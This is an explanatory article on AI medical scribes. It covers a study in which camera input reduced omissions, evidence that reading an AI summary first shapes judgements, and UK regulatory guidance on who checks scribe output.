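In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, ten Australian pharmacists wore camera glasses while interviewing simulated patients about their medicines. The researchers refined their prompts on ten recordings and tested the AI scribe on another 100, which contained 2,160 details to record. They then tested it on the same recordings with sound only.

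| | Video and sound | Sound only |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 10 | 358 |
| Commission errors | 36 | 52 |
| Details recorded correctly | 98% | 81% |
| Strength and form of medicine correct | 97% | 28% |

Most of the difference comes from the last row. A medicine's strength is printed on its box, and people in the recordings often didn't read it aloud. People have to explain in words why a patient takes each medicine, and the scribe got that reason right 99% of the time with or without video. The camera therefore gave the model more information rather than making it better at choosing what to include.

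The drop from 358 to 10 is probably larger than it would be in a clinic. Every simulated patient had the packets to hand, the lighting was good and the labels were new. The researchers also tuned the prompts on video, and they acknowledge that the sound-only version might improve with its own prompts.

The scribe's remaining gaps were easy to see because, in all ten omissions with video, it marked a detail as missing when it was available. It also gave the pharmacist a transcript and still images of the packets, and the researchers could fill all ten gaps from these. The 36 commission errors were less obvious, because a wrong strength looks like any other entry.

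### Reading the source before the summary

A reader who already knows the source can compare the summary with it. The best recent evidence on reading order comes from a shopping study, *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), in which 278 people saw the descriptions of four Amazon products. For each product, half then read an AI summary followed by four customer reviews, and the other half read the reviews first. All participants rated the product after each step.

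The AI summary moved people's attitudes by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when they read it first, but by only 0.4 when they had already read the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second. People also underestimated the summary's influence. They ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, although it had moved their ratings more than the reviews had in 27% to 28%.

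This is only indirect support for reading the source first. Wang and colleagues measured how much a summary influenced people, not whether they noticed omissions. They made their summaries by reversing the judgements in real ones, so that "easy to use" became "difficult to use". A contradiction like that is much easier to notice than a missing fact, yet participants described the information as sufficient in 89% of answers when the summary and reviews agreed and still in 81% when they conflicted. Participants were also imagining a purchase for a friend, and had four short reviews to read instead of a long record.

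The reviews still changed people's minds when they came second, so whether a reader opens the source may matter more than when. Reading the whole source first would also use up most of the time the summary was supposed to save. A doctor with five minutes could instead write down the questions the decision depends on before opening the summary, then check the record for answers the summary doesn't give. This method borrows the idea behind the experiment, but the experiment didn't test it.

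### What British regulators require

In Great Britain, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. On 29 July 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) explained how it applies this rule to scribes in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*. Under this guidance, a scribe that only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a device, nor is a tool that drafts a discharge summary from the patient's record. The same scribe becomes a device if its maker advertises that it guides diagnosis, or if it suggests treatments or orders tests by itself.

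Suppliers of summary-only scribes still have duties because NHS England applies its clinical safety standards to all digital products in the health service, whether or not they are medical devices. In its guidance, NHS England lists missing critical information as a possible hazard and tells organisations to ask suppliers for evidence on omissions, audit notes regularly, and collect their own monitoring data instead of relying on the manufacturer's. Buyers should also ask for the rules used to count omissions in any reported omission rate.

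The clinician has to do the final check on an AI scribe's output. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from NHS England and the MHRA, told NHS boards that users remain responsible for "reviewing, validating and approving" the output before anyone relies on it for patient care. Boards should also make sure that staff are trained and know how to report incidents, and that the organisation has considered automation bias. Contracts should let the organisation audit the product, including when the supplier updates the AI model.

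The rules are less clear about software that points out gaps. The MHRA's examples of products that are not devices include software that shows clinicians "reminders or checks for potentially missing data". But NHS England wants suppliers to guard against users asking a scribe to "identify missing consultation components", especially if the scribe isn't registered as a device. One way to reconcile the two is to separate gaps in the record from gaps in the care. "No allergy status recorded" describes an empty field, while "you should have asked about chest pain" is clinical advice. A cautious supplier might avoid both kinds of message, and readers would lose a useful warning.

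Australia's regulator examined 12 AI scribes and found that eight had functions beyond note-taking that made them medical devices, although no supplier had registered one, according to Yesil (2026), in *AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules*.

### Relying on the clinician's signature

There is a good case for making the clinician sign the note. The clinician was in the room and may be the only person who knows about a finding that nobody said aloud. A signature also shows who is answerable for it. Patients, carers and the public consistently stressed the importance of human oversight to the expert commission behind MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026).

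Critics question how much a doctor's signature can achieve. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* argues that an AI scribe has already filtered the information for relevance by the time the doctor reads the note. It adds that clinicians and hospital trusts will bear more of the responsibility for important omissions than they would if the scribe were a regulated device. NHS England's guidance warns that the trust may be legally liable by default. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates also complain that the policy relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess.

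Doctors may also sign notes without reading them closely. Healthwatch England found that patients are often the ones who notice errors, and Stanciuc points out that a busy clinician who only glances at a fluent note can miss its problems. The MHRA tells manufacturers to reduce risks through design before relying on warnings. By that reasoning, a product should show an empty field where it can, rather than depend on a tired doctor to remember what might be missing.

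A signature is therefore a reasonable way to assign responsibility but weak evidence that a note is complete. Designers could strengthen that evidence by having the clinician enter the diagnosis, medicine changes and follow-up plan before the draft appears. The software could then show where the draft differs from those entries. This would use up some of the time the scribe saves, and it would check only those three items.

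Safety reports give little evidence of how well sign-off works. The MHRA received only five reports about scribes through its Yellow Card scheme in the year to the beginning of May, according to Patient Safety Learning, a UK charity. The agency said the reports concerned incorrect information, failed file saves and patient consent. It did not mention omissions. Experts said many providers don't know about the scheme or are too busy to use it.

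England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) is investigating how scribes may harm hospital patients and who is accountable for their safety. HSSIB expects findings in summer 2027 (*The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*).

The division of responsibility may change before then. The National Commission published its recommendations in September 2026. *Clarity on AI responsibilities in healthcare needed, National Commission says* (Bone, 2026) reports the Commission's view that professionals need to know their responsibilities when they use AI. In HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026), interim chief executive Rosie Benneyworth welcomed the focus on sharing responsibility between developers, providers, regulators and professionals. The government has accepted all 44 recommendations, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government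 backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). For now, the clinician who signs the note remains responsible for checking what the scribe left out.
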